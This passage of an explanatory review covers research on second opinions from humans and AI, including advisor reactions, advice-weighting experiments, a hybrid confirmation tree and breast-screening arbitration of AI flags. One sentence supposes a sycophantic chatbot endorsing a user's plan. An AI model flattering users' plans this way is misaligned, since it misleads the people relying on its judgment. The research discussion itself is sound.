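Only the first experiment used people with real experience of advising, although the results are often taken to be about professionals. In the other three, members of the public imagined working in fields such as travel, finance and nutrition. Participants had no actual client, fee or professional duty, and they rated their willingness to help instead of giving advice. A doctor who feels slighted may still examine the patient just as carefully. Spassova expects the reaction to be weaker when advisor and client have worked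 together for a long time.

Real advisors may also object to AI second opinions for a practical reason, because responding to them takes time. A Canadian lawyer, writing in National Magazine, describes a client who kept sending long AI-generated "second opinions" on the case. They sounded confident, but the lawyer thought that explaining everything that made them unhelpful would probably be a waste of time, which the client would presumably have had to pay for. This is one lawyer's account, but it suggests that advisors may respond better to a short, specific question drawn from an AI's answer than to the whole answer.

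Spassova and Palmeira think clients are better off, for now, not telling advisors that they consulted an AI. That may protect the relationship, but it can make the advisor's review less thorough when the client wants an AI-endorsed plan checked. An accountant who doesn't know that a chatbot worked out the tax consequences of a house sale may assume that another professional did, and not check them. A client can reduce this risk without mentioning AI by saying that nobody qualified has checked the figures.

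### Advisors who know that someone may check

Advisors can also change their advice in response to a second opinion, which Sah and Loewenstein's experiments were mainly designed to test. In both experiments, advisors with a conflict of interest were less honest when they knew the client could hear from someone else. In the first, advisors who knew that the client would also hear from an unbiased second advisor overstated the number of dots by 173 on average, compared with 105 for those who had no second advisor or didn't know about one. In the second, merely giving the client the option to buy another opinion increased the exaggeration from 112 to 173.

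Sah and Loewenstein think the second advisor gave the first an excuse to exaggerate. A client who can get a second opinion may seem distrustful, and the advisor may then treat the relationship as purely commercial. In the first experiment, advisors who knew about the second advisor admitted to caring more about their own payoff and less about helping, which fits this explanation. They might instead have exaggerated to make up for the influence they expected to lose to the other advisor. The third experiment is evidence against this, because advisors exaggerated most when the second opinion was poor and expensive, and so least likely to influence anyone.

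| Second opinion available | Average exaggeration by first advisor | Clients who got the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed, 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
| Fully informed, $3 | 115 | 46% |
| Ten-second look, 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| Ten-second look, $3 | 157 | 9% |

Advisors were most honest when the client could easily afford an expert who would expose them. This experiment did not test advisors working alone, but 70 is well below the averages of 120 and 112 for such advisors in the first two experiments. Access to a good, cheap second opinion therefore probably improved the first advisor's advice, including for clients who never bought the second opinion.

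Advisors also exaggerated less when they might advise the same client again. In the fourth experiment, with 632 advisors, a second opinion raised the average exaggeration from 46 to 70 when advisors expected to advise the client only once. With possible repeat business, the average was 37 without a second opinion and 31 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clients usually gained from a second opinion, even when it made the first advisor's advice worse. In the first experiment, 48% of clients with two advisors got the right answer, compared with 29% of clients with one. Clients with two advisors gave more weight to the unbiased one, but the biased one still influenced them. The stakes were a few dollars in vouchers, and advisors in the first three experiments knew the right answer, so exaggerating meant lying. Most real advisors who earn commissions are less certain of the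 truth and can more easily believe their own recommendations.

In Spassova and Palmeira's studies the other advisor was an AI, but the studies measured advisors' willingness to work with the client, not whether their advice became more biased. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that the effect of an AI would depend on how good the advisor thinks it is. A chatbot costs almost nothing to consult, so a broker who believes it can spot an overpriced fund has reason to be honest. A broker who thinks it is useless may treat it like the ten-second look and exaggerate more. If advisors do regard AI as far inferior to themselves, exaggeration may be the more common reaction, even where the AI is good enough to catch it.

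## What people do when an AI and a human disagree

In most of the experiments described so far, each participant had only one advisor, so the results don't show what people do when an AI and a person give them conflicting advice. Someone who gives an AI's advice a weight of 0.45 when it is their only advice may give it much less weight after a friend or doctor disagrees.

### Measuring the influence of two advisors

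For numerical estimates, researchers can extend the weight of advice to a second advisor by treating the final estimate as a mixture of three numbers:

final estimate = w1 × first estimate + w2 × AI's advice + w3 × human's advice

The three weights add up to 1. Suppose a judge's first estimate is 100, the AI's estimate is 140, the human advisor's is 90 and the judge's final estimate is 115. Weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 would produce that result, but so would weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Researchers therefore can't work out the weights from a single decision. They need many decisions in which the advisors disagree by different amounts, so that they can find the weights that best predict the final estimates. As with one advisor, the fitted weights measure how much influence each advisor had, not how much each deserved.

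For a choice between two options, the simplest measure is how often people finally choose the AI's option when the human recommends the other one. A person's first choice complicates this measure because it always matches one advisor's recommendation. Someone who was already against an operation and sides with the doctor who advises against it may not have been influenced by the doctor. Researchers can address this by recording first choices, or by comparing people who hear both advisors with people who hear only the AI.

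*The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports an early direct test. The researchers gave two groups the same share price forecasts, but told one group that they came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method. In a second study, participants received advice attributed to both sources. People gave more weight to the advice attributed to the expert. But "expert" is a strong label. Hou and Jung's participants also gave a group of experts more weight than any machine, but gave an ordinary worker less. A statistical method from 2009 also couldn't explain its forecast or answer questions about it.

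Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, estimated all three weights, although both advisors were presented as AIs. The 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert.

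When participants saw only the enterprise AI's advice, they gave it a weight of 0.65 and their own first forecast a weight of 0.35. When they also saw the personal AI's advice, they gave 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. The second advisor seems to have reduced only the weight given to the first advisor. If a human second opinion works the same way, asking a friend would reduce the AI's influence but not the weight people give their own initial view. This result is tentative because the rounds with one and two advisors used different tasks in a fixed order, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.65 weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79.

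Which advisor appears to have more influence also depends on how the weight is calculated. In rounds with one advisor, the fitted weight was higher for the enterprise AI (0.65) than for the human expert (0.55). But when Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the ordinary weight of advice for each round and averaged it across participants, it was higher for the human (0.44) than for the AI (0.38). The fitted weights depend more on rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. With only 138 rounds for each advisor, there is too little data to tell which had more influence.

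### Adding a second opinion to an AI's advice

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three preregistered experiments on whether a second opinion helps people who already have an AI's advice. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, and the reviewer's own star rating determined the right answer. The AI was a small language model trained for the task, and it got 15 of the 20 reviews right. The researchers deliberately kept it mediocre to have enough mistakes to study. Participants earned $1.20, plus five cents for each correct answer if they got more than 65% right.

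The second opinions came from a pool of 34 other workers, who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers picked the three who had agreed with the AI most often, three who had agreed about half the time and the three who had agreed least. In the first experiment, 428 participants saw the AI's answer either alone or with one of these workers' answers.

Second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI by 0.26 standard deviations when they came from the peers who agreed with it most, and by 0.44 when they came from those who agreed least. They also increased under-reliance by 0.14 to 0.22. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

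The two effects roughly cancelled out because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. With the high-agreement peers, participants followed 12 percentage points less of the AI's wrong advice and rejected 6 points more of its right advice. The first effect applies to a quarter of the reviews and the second to three-quarters, so

change in accuracy = 0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 ≈ −1.6 points

If people reacted the same way to other AIs, a second opinion like this would improve decisions only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the second opinion would lower accuracy by about 5 points. The loss would presumably be smaller if people knew the AI was that accurate, because they would dismiss more objections.

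### Who was right when they disagreed

Lu and colleagues report how often the peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, this is enough to work out who was right when the peers and the AI disagreed.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Were right | Disagreements per 20 reviews | AI right in those disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
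| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 4.7 | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 10 | 73% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 14 | 74% |

The AI was right in most disagreements with every group, so a participant who knew only these rates should have sided with it each time. The low-agreement peers did worse than a coin toss, yet their opinions reduced over-reliance the most, simply because they disagreed with so much of what the AI said, including most of its correct answers.

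Participants were not good at telling which objections were justified, so they did not benefit from them. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion followed the AI about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. An objection from a high-agreement peer lowered these rates to 67% and 55%. Reliance on the AI therefore fell by about 20 percentage points when the objection was mistaken and 24 when it was correct.

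A peer's agreement didn't make people rely on the AI more. When the AI was wrong, participants who had access to second opinions followed it less than the control group did, even on reviews where the peer agreed with it. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the overall amount of disagreement as a rough guide to how good the AI was, and so trusted it less in general. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which tests having a human and an AI decide independently instead of one advising the other, also finds that people can't distinguish right from wrong AI advice well enough.

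Participants may have been especially bad at this because they hardly read the reviews. They spent an average of about five to eight seconds on each one, though the reviews were 280 to 300 words long. Many probably skimmed a few words and chose between the labels on the screen. An objection is most useful when it makes someone look at the evidence again, and participants had little reason to do that for five cents. The peers also gave no reasons, so participants couldn't judge an objection on its merits. Participants with medium- or low-agreement peers spent somewhat longer on each review, and those with low-agreement peers became more confident in their correct answers, but neither group became detectably more accurate.

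### Changing the source or waiting to be asked

In the second experiment, 516 new participants saw the same peers' answers, but the researchers told some of them that the answers came from another AI. The label made little difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that received second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three of them. This time, accuracy fell significantly in two groups, one with the human label and one with the AI label.

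People may therefore react to an objection because it conflicts with the AI's answer, whoever makes it. A second AI may still be less useful than a second human. The "second AI" in this experiment made human mistakes because its answers came from people, whereas a real one would probably share more of the first AI's errors and so object less often when the first was wrong.

The third experiment tested whether people would do better if they could decide when to get a second opinion. The 336 participants either saw only the AI's answer or could also click a button to see a peer's. The button still increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Most people never clicked it. Only 31 participants in the high-agreement group and 44 in the low-agreement group asked for at least one second opinion in 20 reviews.

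The researchers then compared people who had clicked the button with similar people who had no button. In the high-agreement group, those who clicked followed 47% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right advice. They were accurate 73% of the time and their matches 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both would have scored 75% by following the AI every time. In the low-agreement group, those who clicked followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice.

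This is weak evidence that asking selectively helps. The comparison matched people on age, education, a short test of reflective thinking and other measures, but people who click to ask may also care more about getting the answers right, and the measures might not capture that. They also weren't much better at choosing when to ask than at judging objections. Those in the high-agreement group asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

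These results apply most directly to people who label data quickly for small payments. Someone whose plan to sell their house was endorsed by an AI would spend longer on the decision than they did, and would usually choose an advisor they know and ask for reasons. Any of these differences could help them recognise a justified objection. But mistaken objections would still be a problem, and a bigger one as AI improves, because a larger share of the plans a human objects to will be good.

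### When an AI contradicts a doctor

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) concerns disagreements between an AI and a radiologist, whereas the human advisors in the film-review experiments had no special knowledge. The researchers asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that they had been screened for lung cancer. The less worrying reading of the scan was a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer, with a recommendation to repeat the scan in six months. The more worrying one was a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk, with a recommendation to have another type of scan immediately. The researchers varied whether the radiologist or the AI gave the more worrying reading, and asked participants which test they would choose.

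| Reading | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|
| Radiologist not worried, no AI | 37.0% |
| Neither worried | 36.7% |
| AI worried, radiologist not | 52.1% |
| Radiologist worried, AI not | 64.5% |

The last two rows contain the same two readings with the sources swapped, so they show whose opinion counted for more. Compared with cases where neither source gave a warning, a warning from the AI raised the share of participants choosing the immediate scan by about 15 percentage points, and a warning from the radiologist raised it by about 28. Participants gave the radiologist more weight, but the AI's warning still led roughly one in seven of them to reject advice to wait when they would otherwise have followed it.

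Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may lose patients' confidence by recommending less testing than the AI, but not by recommending more. Participants rated the radiologist who recommended less at 6.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. The finding that recommending more does not reduce confidence is less certain, because the radiologist in the comparison groups always advised waiting. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would have followed a radiologist who recommended the immediate scan with no AI to contradict it. That share might have been well above 64.5%.

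Many participants may have taken the warning seriously, whether it came from the AI or the radiologist, because an extra scan is a small burden compared with a missed cancer. People who like to do everything medically possible agreed more with the radiologist when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI did, and less when they recommended less testing. When two advisors disagree, people can side with the one who recommends what they already wanted and feel that they have followed advice.

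An AI's opinion can also change how patients see the doctor. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 135 US adults a short online stress-management session with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. When CareBot disagreed, participants saw more medical uncertainty and, as a result, trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but also thought the doctor was lazier, perhaps because the doctor seemed to have left some of the thinking to the AI.

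The paper's abstract links perceived laziness to agreement, but the university's own account, Tutella's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026), links it to disagreement. The abstract is the better source. According to Tutella, disagreement increased uncertainty most among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might disagree, for example because its training data included few similar patients.

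Dr. Alex was a chatbot, so the experiment tested one AI contradicting another that was playing a human. The effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. This fits the idea that the effects would also occur with real doctors, but doesn't establish it. The study measured trust and impressions after a conversation about everyday stress, and no participant had to decide whether to have a serious treatment.

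Agreement from an AI does not reliably reassure patients. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read a doctor's profile that said the doctor's diagnoses matched those of either an AI or human experts 90% of the time. Neither claim significantly changed how credible the doctor seemed or whether people intended to visit. But among people with low or moderate faith in machines, the claim about AI made the doctor seem less competent and trustworthy. In the radiology experiment too, an AI that agreed with the radiologist made no detectable difference to how many people followed the advice.

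### Losing confidence without changing one's mind

Contrary advice can affect people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Soleimanof and Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems*. The 440 participants each talked briefly with another person, then decided how much money to give them. They predicted how much the other person had given in return and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as an AI's, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction, and answered again.

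People were less confident after the advice, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. Someone who kept the same prediction would have a weight of advice of 0, even if the advice had made them less sure. Similarly, a friend who fails to change someone's mind about an AI-endorsed plan may still leave them unsure enough to check it or delay signing.

The larger drop among those who rejected the advice may be rational, because they still had all of the disagreement to explain, some of which they would have removed by moving toward the advisor's answer. The experiment had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the drop may have come from thinking about the question again.

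Losing confidence helps most when the first answer was wrong. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide. As Salvador points out, the study used invented advice rather than a working chatbot's, so it can't show whether people lose confidence more readily when the AI is right.

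### Advisors who expect clients to ask an AI

A human advisor who expects the client to ask a chatbot as well might change the recommendation to offset what the chatbot will say. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model of this situation, the client averages their own view with whatever advice they receive, weighting each source by how much they trust it. The advisor wants the client's final estimate to match a particular target. The advisor can predict the AI's answer, for instance by asking the same chatbot, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

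Suppose a homeowner and an estate agent both think a house is worth 300, and an AI says 330. The owner gives equal weight to every opinion, including their own. If the agent says 300, the owner stays at 300 without asking the AI, but moves to 310 after asking it. If the agent knows that the owner will ask the AI, the agent can keep the owner at 300 by saying 270, because the average of 300, 270 and 330 is 300.

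If there is only a 50% chance that the owner will ask the AI, the agent's best recommendation is about 291. Owners who ask then end up at about 307 and those who don't at about 295. Neither group gets exactly the right answer, but the average squared error falls from 50 to about 35. Owners who never use AI get worse advice than before, because the agent is correcting for AI advice they haven't heard.

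The general formula is

recommendation = target + (target − client's view)/a + D × (target − AI's answer)

Here a is the client's trust in the advisor relative to their own view. The second term would apply even if AI didn't exist. It makes the advisor overshoot, because a client who gives some weight to their own view will move only part of the way. The third term offsets the AI's answer, and its strength is

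D = (1 + 1/a) × p × t / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)

where p is the chance that the client consults the AI, and t is the AI's weight relative to the combined weight of the advisor and the client's own view. In the example, a is 1, while p and t are both 0.5, so D is about 0.31. The AI's answer is 30 above the target, so the agent goes about 9 below it.

The adjustment grows as clients become more likely to consult the AI. As trust in the AI rises, the adjustment first grows and then shrinks, because the advisor has little reason to offset an AI with little influence and can't offset one that the client trusts completely. If the client thinks the AI knows personal details that the advisor doesn't, the client trusts the AI more relative to the advisor, and the advisor's expected error increases.

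The advisor can hit the target exactly only if they know whether the client will consult the AI. This gives clients a reason to tell an honest advisor what a chatbot has said, despite Spassova and Palmeira's suggestion that they keep it to themselves. But if the advisor's target is the price that earns them the largest commission rather than the truth, telling them about the AI makes it easier for them to steer the client. Even an honest advisor can do harm by offsetting correct AI advice that deserved more weight.

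In the model, clients take recommendations at face value. A client who suspected the agent of lowering a recommendation to offset the AI would adjust it back up. The strategy also suits prices and forecasts, which an advisor can adjust by small amounts, better than yes-or-no choices such as whether to have an operation. Liu and Sinchaisri show that advisors should adjust less if departing from their usual recommendation would harm them, as it might harm a professional whose reputation depends on accurate valuations.

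The researchers tested a simpler version in the city-manager game. They set the enterprise AI's advice as far from the right answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so averaging the two would have given a perfect forecast. Participants' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise advice was unadjusted, but the difference could be due to chance. Errors remained because participants also gave weight to their own first forecasts and didn't always weight the two advisors equally. The researchers could adjust the advice this way only because they knew the right answers, and an estate agent wouldn't know them.

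Predicting who will consult an AI may also be difficult. In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 30% when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code, and three always did. An advisor who assumes that every client is equally likely to ask an AI would therefore adjust too much for some and too little for others.

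It is also unclear whether human advisors follow the model. In Sah and Loewenstein's study, advisors earned more when clients guessed too high. Under the model, they should have exaggerated most when the client was likely to hear an honest, well-informed second opinion that would pull the guess back down, but they exaggerated least in that case. The model does not include advisors' fear of being exposed.

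## How often an independent second human catches an AI's error

In the film-review experiments, people saw the AI's answer first and then decided whether to believe a human who objected to it, which they did badly. A second human should have a better chance of correcting an AI if they haven't seen its answer and can make the final decision. Researchers have tested this arrangement on answers collected in earlier experiments. Breast screening programmes use a partial version, in which radiologists decide what to do about X-rays that only an AI has flagged as suspicious.

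### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choices between two options. A human and an AI first decide independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. The result is the same as if all three had always voted and the majority had won.

The final answer is right if the first human and the AI are both right, if the AI is wrong but both humans are right, or if the first human is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If each human is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

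accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Suppose humans are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56% of cases, only the human is right in 14%, and only the AI is right in 24%. If 70% of each kind of disagreement is resolved correctly, the overall accuracy is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8%, or 82.6%, which is better than either could do alone. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

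| | AI is right (800 cases) | AI is wrong (200 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First human agrees with the AI | 560 | 60 |
| First human disagrees, tie-breaker backs the AI | 168 | 42 |
| First human disagrees, tie-breaker rejects the AI's answer | 72 | 98 |

In the tree, the humans correct only 98 of the AI's 200 errors, or 49%, because both of them have to be right (0.7 × 0.7). In 60 cases the first human makes the same mistake as the AI, so nobody asks the tie-breaker. In another 42, the first human is right but the tie-breaker makes the AI's mistake. The humans also overturn 72 of the AI's right answers, which leaves a net gain of 26 cases.

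The 49% correction rate doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy, but the net gain does. If the AI were right in 95% of 1,000 decisions, the same two humans would correct about 25 of its 50 errors and overturn about 86 of its 950 right answers, lowering accuracy from 95% to 89%. If the humans are right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, that limit rises to nearly 99%.

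### Cases that are hard for everyone

Assuming that errors are independent is generous, because a case that misleads an AI often misleads people too. Suppose that half of the 1,000 cases are easy, with humans right 90% of the time and the AI 95%, and the other half are hard, with humans right 50% of the time and the AI 65%. Overall, humans are still right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. But 175 of the AI's 200 errors are on hard cases, where the chance that both humans are right is only 25%. The tree corrects 64 errors, or 32%, but overturns 86 right answers, so its accuracy is 77.8%, slightly below the AI's 80%.

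When the two humans share errors with each other but not with the AI, the tree corrects more of the AI's errors but also overturns more of its right answers. Berger and colleagues model shared errors by assuming that one decision-maker sometimes repeats another's answer. If the tie-breaker repeats the first human's answer 40% of the time in the original example, the tree corrects 57% of the AI's errors, because the tie-breaker is more likely to be right when the first human is. It also overturns 17% of the AI's right answers instead of 9%, and accuracy again falls to about 78%.

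Real data look more like these examples than like the independent one. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets of skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. In five of the six, human answers resembled each other more than they resembled the AI's. The tree was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets.

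For a personal decision, the first human is usually the person with the plan. If a sycophantic chatbot approves the plan, the two agree, and under the tree's rule no one consults the second human, a problem these datasets don't cover. To avoid this, the person would have to ask the AI without revealing which option they favour, or ask the second human even when the AI agrees.

### Tie-breakers compared with people who receive AI advice

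*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with giving people an AI's advice and letting them decide. Its ten datasets contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. In four of them, doctors judged skin lesions or colonoscopy video clips. The others cover book and beer reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest. To simulate the tree, the researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI advice and treated one as the first human and the other as the tie-breaker.

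The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for fake hotel reviews.

The improvement came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, not from stopping more of its mistakes. When the first human and the AI disagreed, tie-breakers backed the AI 71% of the time if it was right and rejected its answer 47% of the time if it was wrong. People who received AI advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

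The AI was right in 77% of cases. It disagreed with the first human and was right in about 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. At these average rates, 1,000 cases would include roughly 230 AI errors.

| | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker settles disagreements | about 60 | about 60 |
| Person with AI advice decides | about 105 | about 140 |

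An independent tie-breaker corrected roughly a quarter of the AI's errors, while people who received the AI's advice corrected nearly half. The tie-breaker procedure was still more accurate because it overturned far fewer of the AI's correct answers. Its corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out, so on average it was about as accurate as the AI alone.

People with AI advice and tie-breakers were about equally poor at telling a good AI answer from a bad one. The first group rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 66% of the right advice, a difference of 14 points. Tie-breakers rejected 47% of the wrong advice and 29% of the right advice, a difference of 18 points. People in the first group already had their own answer and mostly kept it, while tie-breakers had none.

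A tie-breaker who rejects wrong answers 47% of the time does slightly worse than a coin toss, perhaps because the AI's errors were concentrated on cases that people also found hard. If the errors had been independent, tie-breakers would have been as accurate on the cases the AI got wrong as on any others.

Explanations from the AI didn't remove the tree's advantage. In four of the datasets, other participants had seen the AI's reasons as well as its answer, in 16 different formats. The tree was more accurate than these people in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it did worse all used the hotel reviews. Unaided humans were right only 51% of the time on those reviews, about the same as guessing, so using them as tie-breakers couldn't improve on an AI that was right 87% of the time.

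The researchers reused answers that people had given without knowing that a human and an AI disagreed, so no one in these datasets acted as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker might do better than 47%, because someone who knows a case is disputed might look at it more carefully and could ask the first human for their reasons. In four of the datasets, no one had answered the same question both with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how people responded to advice by comparing those who received it with those who didn't.

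The AIs were mostly small models trained for one task, and their accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. The only chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, scored 52% on news headlines, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. A current model would probably make fewer errors on many of these tasks, but people might find its remaining errors harder to notice. The tree could well still outperform people with AI advice, since its advantage came from accepting right answers, but it is less likely to still match the AI alone.

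### A better tie-breaker

If the tie-breaker in the first example is an expert who is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the tree corrects 63% of the AI's errors (0.7 × 0.9) and its accuracy rises from 82.6% to 90.2%. Even a perfect tie-breaker would correct only 70% of the errors, because the first human agrees with the AI on the other 30% and those cases never reach the tie-breaker. Swapping the two humans' roles would give the same accuracy, but the expert would have to judge every case instead of only the 38% on which the first human and the AI disagree.

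*Beyond AI advice* reports a similar pattern in five of the studies it reanalyses. The researchers divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the tree was than the first human with AI advice.

| First human | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | 9.3 | 17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
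| Strong | −2.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

When the tie-breaker was weak, people would have done slightly better to take the AI's advice and decide for themselves. For most people facing a major decision, this is a reason to look for someone who knows the subject, such as a lawyer who handles similar disputes, rather than ask the nearest willing friend. The figures compare people within one task, so they don't show how much better a professional would do than a friend.

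### One objection or two

The AI's answer counts as one vote out of three in the tree, so when the AI has approved a plan, two humans must object to stop it. This is a weak safeguard, and a stricter rule would stop more bad plans.

Berger and colleagues discuss two older ways for two people to decide on a proposal. In a *hierarchy*, both must approve it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. If the AI approves everything, the tree works like a polyarchy, and if the AI rejects everything, it works like a hierarchy. Applied to 1,000 AI-endorsed plans, 200 of them bad, with humans who are independently right 70% of the time, the rules give these results:

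| Rule for stopping a plan | Bad plans stopped (of 200) | Good plans stopped (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans object (the tree) | 98 | 72 |
| The only human consulted objects | 140 | 240 |
| Either of two humans objects | 182 | 408 |

Letting either human stop a plan catches 91% of the bad ones, but it also stops just over half of the good ones. This would be a poor way to make final decisions, but it may be a sensible way to decide when to pause and check. The 91% figure is an overestimate, since people who share the AI's blind spots will object to fewer bad plans.

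### Radiologists and X-rays that only the AI flags

Breast screening provides evidence on how trained people make serious decisions, and later diagnoses show who was right. Specialists look at X-rays of women without symptoms and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. In Britain, two specialists read each X-ray. If they disagree, a further review called *arbitration* decides whether to recall the woman. Some centres also use arbitration when both specialists want a recall.

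Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of the two readers with an AI from Google. They used old X-rays of 45,602 women from two London centres, and 22 specialists arbitrated in pairs. The decisions didn't affect anyone's care, but more than three years of follow-up showed which women had developed cancer. The arbitrators could see the AI's marks on the X-rays, so they weren't independent in the way the tree requires.

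The AI flagged women without cancer 3,124 times, and the arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of those flags (74%). This rate isn't comparable to the tie-breakers' 47%, because about 93% of the cases in arbitration involved no cancer. An arbitrator who dismissed every flag without looking at the case would have removed every false alarm.

A fairer test is how the arbitrators handled cases where the AI was right. They dismissed its correct cancer flags for 93 women. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 caused symptoms before the next screening, and 52 were found at that screening, about three years later.

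The arbitrators could hardly distinguish cancers that the original screening had missed from the AI's false alarms. The published detection rates imply that the AI flagged about 105 women with missed cancers. The arbitrators dismissed 80 of these flags, or roughly three-quarters, which is about the same share as for false alarms. They dismissed very few flags for cancers that human readers had found the first time. The arbitrators therefore mostly overruled the AI on the cancers that people find hard to see, where it could have added most.

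Some of these dismissals were reasonable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject the mark even though the woman had cancer. In 44, the AI had marked the cancer correctly, though in 20 of those it had also marked other places. In the other four, who had more than one cancer, it had found one and missed another.

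The arbitrators also had earlier X-rays, which the AI didn't use, for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the women in arbitration after an AI reading. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers because they saw no change since the earlier image.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage along with most of its false alarms. Before arbitration, the AI and one human together flagged 32% of the cancers that would cause symptoms before the next screening, compared with 15% for two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. In the AI group, the share of cancer-free women facing a recall fell from 12% to 3%. The AI and one human did about as well overall as two humans and needed far less reading time, but they didn't find cancers earlier.

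### Arbitration in live screening

In other screening programmes, radiologists have judged AI flags on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Two people read each X-ray as usual without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the case, specialists looked at it again.

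Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did much the same with 15,356 women in Germany, and a meeting of radiologists reviewed the flagged cases. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a different system that alerted radiologists when they had read an X-ray as normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The radiologists could then reconsider.

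| | Extra cases raised by the AI | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 |

In Aberdeen, the specialists dismissed 96% of the flags and decided 63% of the cases within 30 seconds. The most common reason, given in 54% of dismissals, was that the image hadn't notably changed since an earlier one. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have meant bringing back another 12% of all the women for further tests, so the specialists spared many healthy women an unnecessary recall. They also found 11 cancers that the ordinary process had missed, which raised the total from 106 to 117. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, where people had considered a recall and decided against it.

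The researchers don't yet know how many of the 1,290 dismissed cases were cancers, because they don't have three years of follow-up. The German study with 861 extra cases has the same gap. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators had dismissed dozens of real cancers, so the number in Aberdeen is unlikely to be zero.

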